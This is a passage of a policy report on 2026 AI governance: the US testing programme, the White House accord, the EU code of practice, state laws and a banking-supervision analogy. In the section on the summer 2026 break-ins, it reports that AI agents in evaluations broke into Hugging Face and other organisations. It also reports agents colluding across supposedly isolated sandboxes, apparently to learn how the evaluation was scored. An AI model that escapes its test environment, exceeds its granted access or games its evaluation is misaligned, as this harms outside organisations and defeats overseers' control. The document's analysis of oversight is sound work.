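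The administration has considered other measures against Chinese open models. Axios lists trade restrictions on the developers, an official advisory against using the models, and an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. These measures could protect American businesses that might otherwise build on an insecure model, but they would do little about attackers abroad, who can run the weights on their own computers and have no reason to follow an American advisory.

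Bessent said in November that the United States and China would discuss how to share methods for testing advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Shared methods could make it easier for Chinese authorities to test a model before its weights were public, though they would not oblige Moonshot or DeepSeek to delay a release. American officials cannot test a model that early without the developer's cooperation.

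### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for testing only closed models depends partly on how long they stay ahead of open-weight ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the gap at about four months in May 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months that July, but only for cyber tasks. CAISI's figure of about eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro covers one model's overall capability, so it does not necessarily conflict with the others. The British estimate is the most relevant here because the American benchmarks also measure cyber capabilities.

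A developer might give the government a closed model on 1 January, share it with trusted partners on 31 January and release it to the public on 1 March. If a comparable open model were released four months after that public release, anyone could download it around 1 July, or around 1 October if the gap were seven months. The government would have first seen the capability six to nine months earlier.

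Testing closed models is therefore useful even if open ones remain exempt. It shows the government early what open models will probably be able to do, and gives hospitals and banks time to repair their systems. But the warning helps only if they make the repairs, and many organisations are slow to install updates. The safeguards on closed models do not protect them from open ones.

The warning is also less precise than a test of the open model itself. The lag is an estimate, so a particular model could arrive sooner, or be unusually good at hacking relative to its general ability. Officials also would not learn about the new model's unexpected skills or faults until it was public.

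Because the review delays only closed models, it could shorten their public lead over open-weight models. A 30-day delay would cut a four-month lead by about a quarter. The effect would be smaller if the open-weight developer relied on distillation, because it would have to wait for the closed model's output before training on it.

The term "state-of-the-art" is undefined, which causes a further problem, similar to the one in the White House scope clause of July 2023. If it means the best capability on the day of the decision, a model that trails by four months is never covered, so the exemption for open models is almost redundant. If it means a fixed level, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network, open models will pass it within months of the closed ones, and the exemption will leave dangerous models untested. The classified threshold may settle which meaning applies, but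 the public cannot check it.

### Where the thirteen developers stood

Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu all publish model weights and have signed commitments, so publishing weights does not by itself explain why a developer is missing from a list of signatories. But it is the reported reason for the exemption from the US testing programme.

The exemption applies to individual models, so a company can have some models in the programme and others outside it. OpenAI offers some open-weight models, which would be exempt, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". His statement is the clearest public evidence that any of the thirteen developers has taken part. Nolan reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but CBS News notes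 that neither they nor the government has to disclose whether they took part in a review or what it found.

Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They thought Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit models.

| Developer | Meeting of 4 August 2026 | Known participation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attended | Submitted Astra, according to Altman |
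| Anthropic | Attended | Not disclosed; worked with the government on earlier models |
| Google | Attended | Not disclosed; gave the government 3.5 Flash Cyber in July |
| Meta | Attended | Not disclosed; open models exempt |
| Microsoft | Attended | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | Not named in press reports | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia | Attended | Not disclosed; open models exempt |
| xAI | Not named in press reports | Not disclosed |
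| Mistral | Not named in press reports | None known; open models exempt |
| DeepSeek | Not named in press reports | None known; open models exempt |
| Alibaba | Not named in press reports | None known; open models exempt |
| Moonshot | Not named in press reports | None known; open models exempt |
| Zhipu | Not named in press reports | None known; open models exempt |

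## The White House accord of September 2026 and the companies that did not sign

On 29 September 2026, almost four months after the executive order on testing, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The phrase "super intelligence" reflects an executive order of the same day, in which Trump told federal agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence".

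The signatories promised to supervise their own models in four layers, which a law firm's commentary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sets out:

1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
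2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent firm assesses whether the controls are working properly.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills, and the agent finds a way out of the test network. The controls should raise an alarm and cut the connection. If they fail, the internal team has to find out why and repair them. The auditor later checks whether the repaired alarm works, and the directors read the auditor's report.

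The auditor's task is fairly narrow, because a company whose controls work as designed can still release a dangerous model. None of the four layers requires the company to publish an audit or hold a model back, even if the auditor finds that the alarms do not work. All six companies have also signed the Seoul commitments, so their older promise to stop at a danger threshold still stands, but the accord adds nothing to it.

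Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It contained no penalties or timetable, as Stan (2026) pointed out two days later in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The companies agreed on some dates in December.

### How a state dinner led to an accord

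The idea came from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). The week before the signing, Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that they talked about concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch on 29 September. Huang helped win their support.

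All of this comes from several unnamed sources. Stan notes that two more people confirmed Gold's account, and that five people gave *Politico* a similar one. Two of those five said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment.

In 2023 White House officials approached the companies. This time one signatory wrote the first draft and another recruited the rest, apparently from the lunch guests. The process took about a week, and the companies knew which commitments they could carry out, but a text they wrote themselves is unlikely to contain anything they would find hard to accept. Crowell & Moring observe that many developers already had internal safety teams, so for them the second layer was not much of a concession.

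Zuckerberg had objected to a stricter plan a few weeks earlier. In the week of 17 August, Trump called him about a proposed national AI regulator, according to a *Business Insider* story summarised in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to run it should share the president's light-touch approach, but he did not ask Trump to abandon the plan.

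The model for that regulator was FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers. FINRA writes rules and can fine or expel members, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would also have run the other kind of regulator under consideration. A FINRA for AI might still have been much stricter than the accord if membership had been compulsory. Zuckerberg may have offered the accord partly to prevent the creation of such a body, but the accounts of the drafting do not establish that.

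### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch, but neither company signed. Neither seems to have publicly explained why. It is unclear whether anyone asked them to sign or whether they had seen the draft in advance.

Both companies' earlier promises still apply, but by staying out of the accord they avoided promising an external auditor and a board committee.

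The absence of Microsoft and Amazon matters more because they both train and deploy frontier models, and their cloud services also offer customers access to other developers' models. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord purports to represent companies "training and deploying frontier models", and far more companies deploy such models than train them. If OpenAI trains a model and Microsoft runs it for a customer, the accord covers OpenAI's controls during training but does not commit Microsoft to monitoring what the model does on Microsoft's servers.

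### The break-ins of summer 2026

The signatories promised to stop models from hacking, a problem that several of them had just had. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scored.

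On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Nolan mentioned further hacks by AI agents in early August, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of its own in September. Google and Meta models also reportedly entered outside systems during tests. All four companies had signed both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments.

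OpenAI's agents could have broken into Hugging Face in the same way even if every developer in the world had signed in 2023.

The earlier promises also addressed this danger poorly. The break-ins happened during the kind of test that companies promised in 2023 to run. The promise to protect unreleased weights is about people stealing a model, but here the models did the damage. A company could also conscientiously set the thresholds described in the Seoul text and still run its tests on a poorly isolated network. The accord improves on both texts in this respect, but it refers to training and deployment, and a test may be neither.

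OpenAI may also have ignored warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that is right, some staff recognised the problem but could not get their superiors to act on it. A board committee might help if such staff could report to it without executives deciding what it hears.

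The break-ins are therefore good evidence that leaving out some developers was not the main defect of the earlier lists, at least for this kind of accident. They are much weaker evidence about how signatories compare with other developers, because the public learns more about signatories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. A developer that had not promised disclosure, and that few outsiders were watching, might not have revealed that its agents were responsible.

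If signatories and other developers each caused ten break-ins a year, but the signatories disclosed eight and the others one, the public record would make the signatories look eight times as dangerous. The largest signatories probably also run more tests with more capable agents, which gives them more opportunities for accidents.

Accidents during testing also provide little evidence about the misuse of open-weight models after release. A developer's absence from the accord could matter a great deal for that risk.

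### Supporters and critics

Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could join. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Trump argued for self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are very complex, which makes it hard for an outsider to "get into these models". This is a reasonable argument for using the companies' expertise. But the accord relies on outside auditors to examine the companies' controls, so its signatories evidently thought that outsiders could do at least part of the policing.

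*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was far more critical. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He said that the developers make the unsafe decisions and the American people bear the costs. The accord does not change who pays after an accident.

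OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. The plaintiffs allege that it broke a Californian law on unauthorised access to computers, and they argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If they win, the same reasoning could apply to developers that have never signed anything and so are not bound by the accord.

Anthropic was unusually frank about the risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that its models' autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks whether or not they have signed the accord. The accord gives them no comparable duty to the people whose systems their agents might enter.

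Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, said after the meeting that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

The accord could also raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring, because the signatories agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards". Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Joint standards could keep each company from losing business to a less careful rival, but six large companies might choose standards that suit their own size and methods. Small developers would have had no part in writing these standards, and might struggle to meet them if customers or lawmakers later adopted them.

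### The task force and the first deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new body called the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Crowell & Moring lists three other officials who lead it with him, including Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission.

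The task force has a wider job than supervising six companies. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

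*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A task force cannot by itself create a legal duty to report, but California's SB 53 already imposes one.

On 3 December the task force met the signatories and announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reproduces. By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it was to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also made a weaker promise, to "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance with the accord.

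These dates make the accord easier to check. On 1 January an outsider could ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one would have missed an agreed deadline. However, the companies did not have to publish what the auditor found, and the minimum standards were to be internal. No auditor's name seems to have become public by the time of the meeting.

The Federal Trade Commission could in theory act on a missed deadline, as it could on a breach of the 2023 promises, and a promise to hire an auditor by a certain day leaves less room for argument than most of the 2023 wording. Ferguson, who heads the commission, sits on the task force and would know about a breach, but it is unclear whether he would act. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but left out the commission.

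The accord allows for legislation, but only "over time". On the day of the signing, Johnson said that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive. Trump opposed federal legislation, but in October Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, contains many of the accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. States had moved faster. Illinois had required safety audits, and California had created a process for validating AI auditors.

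If Congress turned the accord into a statute, it would have to decide which companies the law covered, since the six signatures would no longer determine that. A definition based on training or deploying frontier models could cover Microsoft and Amazon without their consent, along with new entrants and foreign developers that operate in the United States.

### Where the thirteen developers stood

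Six of the thirteen developers signed the September accord. After the December meeting, the White House listed the same companies, but with SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Officials therefore appear to treat Elon Musk's September signature as binding on SpaceX. The Seoul commitments leave open whether a signatory's commitments also bind its owner.

None of the five developers outside the United States signed. The accord was an arrangement between an American president and American companies, and there is no public sign that anyone approached the five.

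| Developer | Status | Represented at the White House by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president |
| Anthropic | Signed September 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google | Signed September 2026 | Sundar Pichai, chief executive |
| Meta | Signed September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| Microsoft | Attended, did not sign | Satya Nadella, chief executive |
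| Amazon | Attended, did not sign | Jeff Bezos, founder |
| Nvidia | Signed September 2026 | Jensen Huang, chief executive |
| xAI | Signed September 2026; listed as SpaceX in December | Elon Musk, founder |
| Mistral | Not on the list | No one named in press reports |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | No one named in press reports |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | No one named in press reports |
| Moonshot | Not on the list | No one named in press reports |
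| Zhipu | Not on the list | No one named in press reports |

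## The European code of practice: a signatory list with a law behind it

Microsoft and Amazon avoided the promises in the White House accord by not signing it. A company cannot avoid the duties behind the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that way, because they come from a statute, the EU AI Act. The Act applies to every *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops one and places it on the European market under its own name. Signing the code is only one way for a provider to show that it complies.

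The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Who has duties under the Act

All providers of general-purpose models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having *systemic risk*, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Commission's concerns include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models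 under the microscope* (2026).

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. The Commission can also designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. It must publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. The Act therefore uses criteria to produce a named list, as with the largest banks, but the list names models.

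Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and starts selling access to it in France. It has both sets of duties whether or not it has signed the code. If it has signed, it can follow the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, to show that it complies. If it has not, it must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that has not signed compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and they warn that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

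Signing therefore changes how much work a company has to do to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't change its legal duties. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can still fine a signatory that breaks the Act.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The most prominent were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The other 15 were IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

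The list has become shorter since August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 signatories. The official page does not explain the change, but it still lists all the large developers that Euronews named. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that poses systemic risk, so the safety chapter would have no practical effect on them.

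No Chinese developer has signed. Chinese model developers are also missing from a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (张, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. The commentary reports that about 190 organisations had signed that code by August 2026, and names only one that is Chinese-owned, the computer maker Lenovo. It suggests that Chinese companies may fear a conflict with Beijing's limits on sending advanced model weights abroad. That explanation is doubtful for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already let people in other countries download their weights.

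### OpenAI: the whole code

In July 2026 OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the code, as Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported. For a new frontier model, the safety chapter requires roughly the following:

1. OpenAI writes a framework that explains how it assesses severe risks and when it would consider them unacceptable. It gives a copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
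2. It tests the model, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators.
3. It continues with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable.
4. It reports to the AI Office on the model and the tests.
5. It monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days.

The code's promise to continue only if the risks are acceptable closely resembles the one in the Seoul commitments, and OpenAI again sets its own thresholds. But it made the Seoul promise to governments that had no power to overrule it, whereas the AI Office can question the thresholds, run its own tests on the model and require changes.

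The code also requires each signatory to assign four responsibilities for risk within the company, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by the European Commission: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These provisions would be relevant if OpenAI's executives pushed ahead with tests despite warnings from their staff, as the *New York Times* reported.

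OpenAI signed the code almost a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Signing did not prevent the attack, but a public authority had the right to demand an explanation afterwards.

The code could also make up for a broken promise elsewhere. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a safety framework by July 2026. As a full signatory of the European code, it has to write one if any of its models poses systemic risk. The AI Office would receive the framework, but the code requires only a public summary, and only where this is needed to deal with the risks, so the lack of a framework on Mistral's website doesn't show that none exists.

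### xAI: one chapter of three

When xAI signed only the safety chapter in the summer of 2025, it said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It considered the copyright provisions an overreach. Under the White House or Seoul commitments, a company that objected to part of the text had to sign all of it or none.

xAI lost a convenient way to prove compliance by leaving out two chapters. It still needs a copyright policy, technical documentation and a public summary of its training content, and the European Commission notes that the company must show by "alternative adequate means" that it has met these obligations. For example, xAI can design its own copyright policy but must be ready to explain why the policy is good enough.

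The merger with SpaceX does not remove these duties, which fall on whichever company places the model on the European market.

Signing the code also does not protect a company from other European laws. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, after manipulated sexual images made with xAI's Grok appeared there. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that applies regardless of what X or xAI has signed about AI.

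### Meta: no signature

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also argued that it would slow the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

The complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some merit. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and run adversarial tests, and its preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. The code normally requires outside evaluators. By refusing to sign, Meta kept the option of testing a model with its own staff and arguing that this was enough.

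That option may not help Meta much. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said in November 2026 that the law itself requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If the Commission keeps to that reading, Meta will have to hire the evaluators anyway or challenge the Commission in court.

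Kaplan's other objections are to overly strict regulation, and supporting them would require evidence that the code burdens developers more than the Act already does. Meta did sign another European code, on labelling AI-generated content.

Meta builds models large enough for the stricter duties. It reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, almost four times the threshold. That model came out in 2024, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transition period, which ends in August 2027. Newer models don't have this grace period, whether or not their developers signed the code.

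### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a provider to correct problems. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

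The AI Office began by sending letters requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August.

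In one group of questions, on safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after public release. It sent the other group, on copyright and training data, to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions. Early reports said more than 30 companies had received the copyright questions alone. Virkkunen later gave lower figures of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

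The Commission did not publish the names of the companies that received letters. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She told Euractiv that officials had skipped some providers because they were already in close contact with them, so the absence of a letter does not show whether a company is under suspicion.

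By early November all the companies had answered the questions on safety, and officials were studying the replies. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

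Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen admitted that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, which would leave them unable to report some incidents despite their legal duty.

The Act also may not cover the break-ins at all. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of models that escape from a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. One likely reason is that the Act excludes testing before a model is placed on the market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exclusion is a better defence for an unreleased model than for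 one already on sale, so the answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved could decide the matter.

No fine seems to have followed by late November. Several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to escalate if necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of their letter, they also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify training compute figures, because a company that understated its own could stay below the threshold until someone checked.

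### A developer with no European office

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free. The preamble mentions direct downloads as one way of placing a model on the market. A company in Beijing that posts a model's weights on a site serving users in Germany has therefore very likely placed the model on the European market, provided that it acts commercially.

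Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties under certain conditions, though their developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemptions do not cover models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

Whether the safety duties apply is less certain. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) and that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the two figures by six:

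6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the European threshold. Even if R1 had come out after the duties began, the Act would probably not have presumed it posed systemic risk, and the Commission would have had to designate it for those duties to apply. So a criterion-based rule could have missed the same model the Seoul list missed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 may well be above the threshold, but that is a guess based on how quickly training runs have grown.

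The law is even harder to enforce against companies abroad. The Commission sent requests to several Chinese companies and apparently got answers to all its questions on safety, though it has not revealed which questions the Chinese companies received. A company that answers questions may still refuse to pay a fine, and the Commission would struggle to collect from one with no assets or customers in Europe.

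The EU's AI Act has more influence over companies that want European business. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, according to 张, and a customer of that size can insist on seeing the documents the Act requires. If a developer's terms clearly exclude the European market but another company builds the model into a product for that market, the Commission's guidelines treat the second company as the provider, which makes it responsible for a model it did not train.

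The Commission could also order a model's withdrawal, and hosting sites might then remove the file, but this would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

### California and New York

The two American state laws also apply without a signature, and they add a revenue test. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which as amended takes effect in January 2027, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models count as large, and must publish a safety framework, if they and their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither law names the companies it covers, but judging by their size and known models, the laws plausibly apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test, but it is unclear whether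 each has trained a large enough model. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are probably not large developers under the laws, because their 2025 revenue appears to have been too low, and their models may also be below the compute threshold. SB 53 still places some duties, including incident reporting, on smaller developers that pass the compute test.

### Where the thirteen developers stood

Six of the thirteen had signed the whole code by September 2026, and xAI had signed one chapter. The other six had not signed. One of them, Nvidia, does not seem to have explained why.

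| Developer | Code of practice | How it can show compliance with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed in full | By following the code |
| Anthropic | Signed in full | By following the code |
| Google | Signed in full | By following the code |
| Meta | Refused | By other means |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | By following the code |
| Amazon | Signed in full | By following the code |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | By other means |
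| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter | By following the code on safety, by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Mistral | Signed in full | By following the code |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | By other means, for models on the European market |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | By other means, for models on the European market |
| Moonshot | Not on the list | By other means, for models on the European market |
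| Zhipu | Not on the list | By other means, for models on the European market |

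## Voluntary supervision of five Wall Street investment banks, 2004 to 2008

Two decades before the AI code, another European law led five American investment banks to volunteer for supervision in the United States. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. The programme applied to named firms that had agreed to it, so it is the closest counterpart in finance to a voluntary named list. By late September 2008, one of the five was bankrupt, two others had needed buyers, and the SEC was closing the programme.

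### A gap in the law

A large investment bank was a group of companies. The SEC regulated the group's brokerage, which traded securities and held customers' money, but had no general authority over the parent company or many of the brokerage's sister companies. Trouble elsewhere in the group could harm the brokerage, for example if the parent took money out of it to rescue another subsidiary. Congress rewrote much of American financial law in 1999 but did not give any agency authority over the parents of certain large investment banks.

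A European directive of 2002 made this gap a problem for the banks. Unless an American regulator supervised the whole group to an equivalent standard, their European businesses could face extra capital charges or have to form a separate European holding company. The SEC said in *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004), the rule that created the programme, that it intended its supervision to meet the European standard.

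### What the banks gained and what they accepted

The SEC's *net capital rule* requires a brokerage to keep enough liquid assets to pay its customers promptly. When checking whether it has enough, the brokerage deducts an amount from the value of its investments in case their prices fall. Banks in the programme could calculate that amount with their own mathematical models.

The models estimated *value at risk*, a loss that a bank should exceed only rarely. The SEC set the period at ten business days and the confidence level at 99 percent, and multiplied the result by at least three. If a model estimated a 1 in 100 chance of losing more than $100 million in ten days, the brokerage would deduct at least $300 million.

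The SEC expected these deductions to be lower than under the standard method. It received 20 comment letters on its draft, most of them favourable. One commenter objected to using models if they would lower capital requirements, and some questioned whether the SEC had the legal authority to adopt the plan.

In return, each parent company agreed to:

- let the SEC examine its books and those of affiliates that had no other main regulator;
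- report regularly on the finances and risks of the whole group;
- run and document a group-wide system for managing risk;
- calculate a capital ratio under the Basel standards, which an international committee of bank supervisors had written, and warn the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10 percent;
- keep enough liquid assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

Only brokerages with at least $1 billion in capital, before deductions for market and credit risk, could join the program. According to *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, a 2008 audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, the SEC approved the five banks between December 2004 and November 2005. It also approved Citigroup and JP Morgan, but left their supervision to the Federal Reserve, which already supervised them.

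These terms were much stricter than those of the White House or Seoul commitments, which gave no government the right to inspect a signatory's books. The banks also had more reason to stay, because a bank that left would have lost its favourable capital treatment and needed another way to satisfy European supervisors.

### The five banks in 2008

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five and had a large exposure to mortgage securities. It held about $33 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of about 3 percent in the assets' value could have wiped out that capital. In June 2007, two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on *subprime* mortgages, which are loans to borrowers who do not meet the normal requirements.

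In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was short of cash. Lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral, and clients moved their money elsewhere. On Friday 14 March the Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding through JP Morgan, but this was not enough. JP Morgan agreed to buy Bear Stearns that Sunday, again with the New York Fed's support.

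The SEC then worked with the other four banks to increase their liquid assets and borrow for longer periods. It also invited New York Fed examiners to review their funding. But on 15 September, Lehman Brothers announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch. On 21 September, the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which made the Fed their main supervisor.

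| Investment bank | What happened in 2008 | Group supervisor afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | Agreed in March to a sale to JP Morgan | Federal Reserve, as part of JP Morgan |
| Lehman Brothers | Filed for bankruptcy in September | None, as the group was in bankruptcy |
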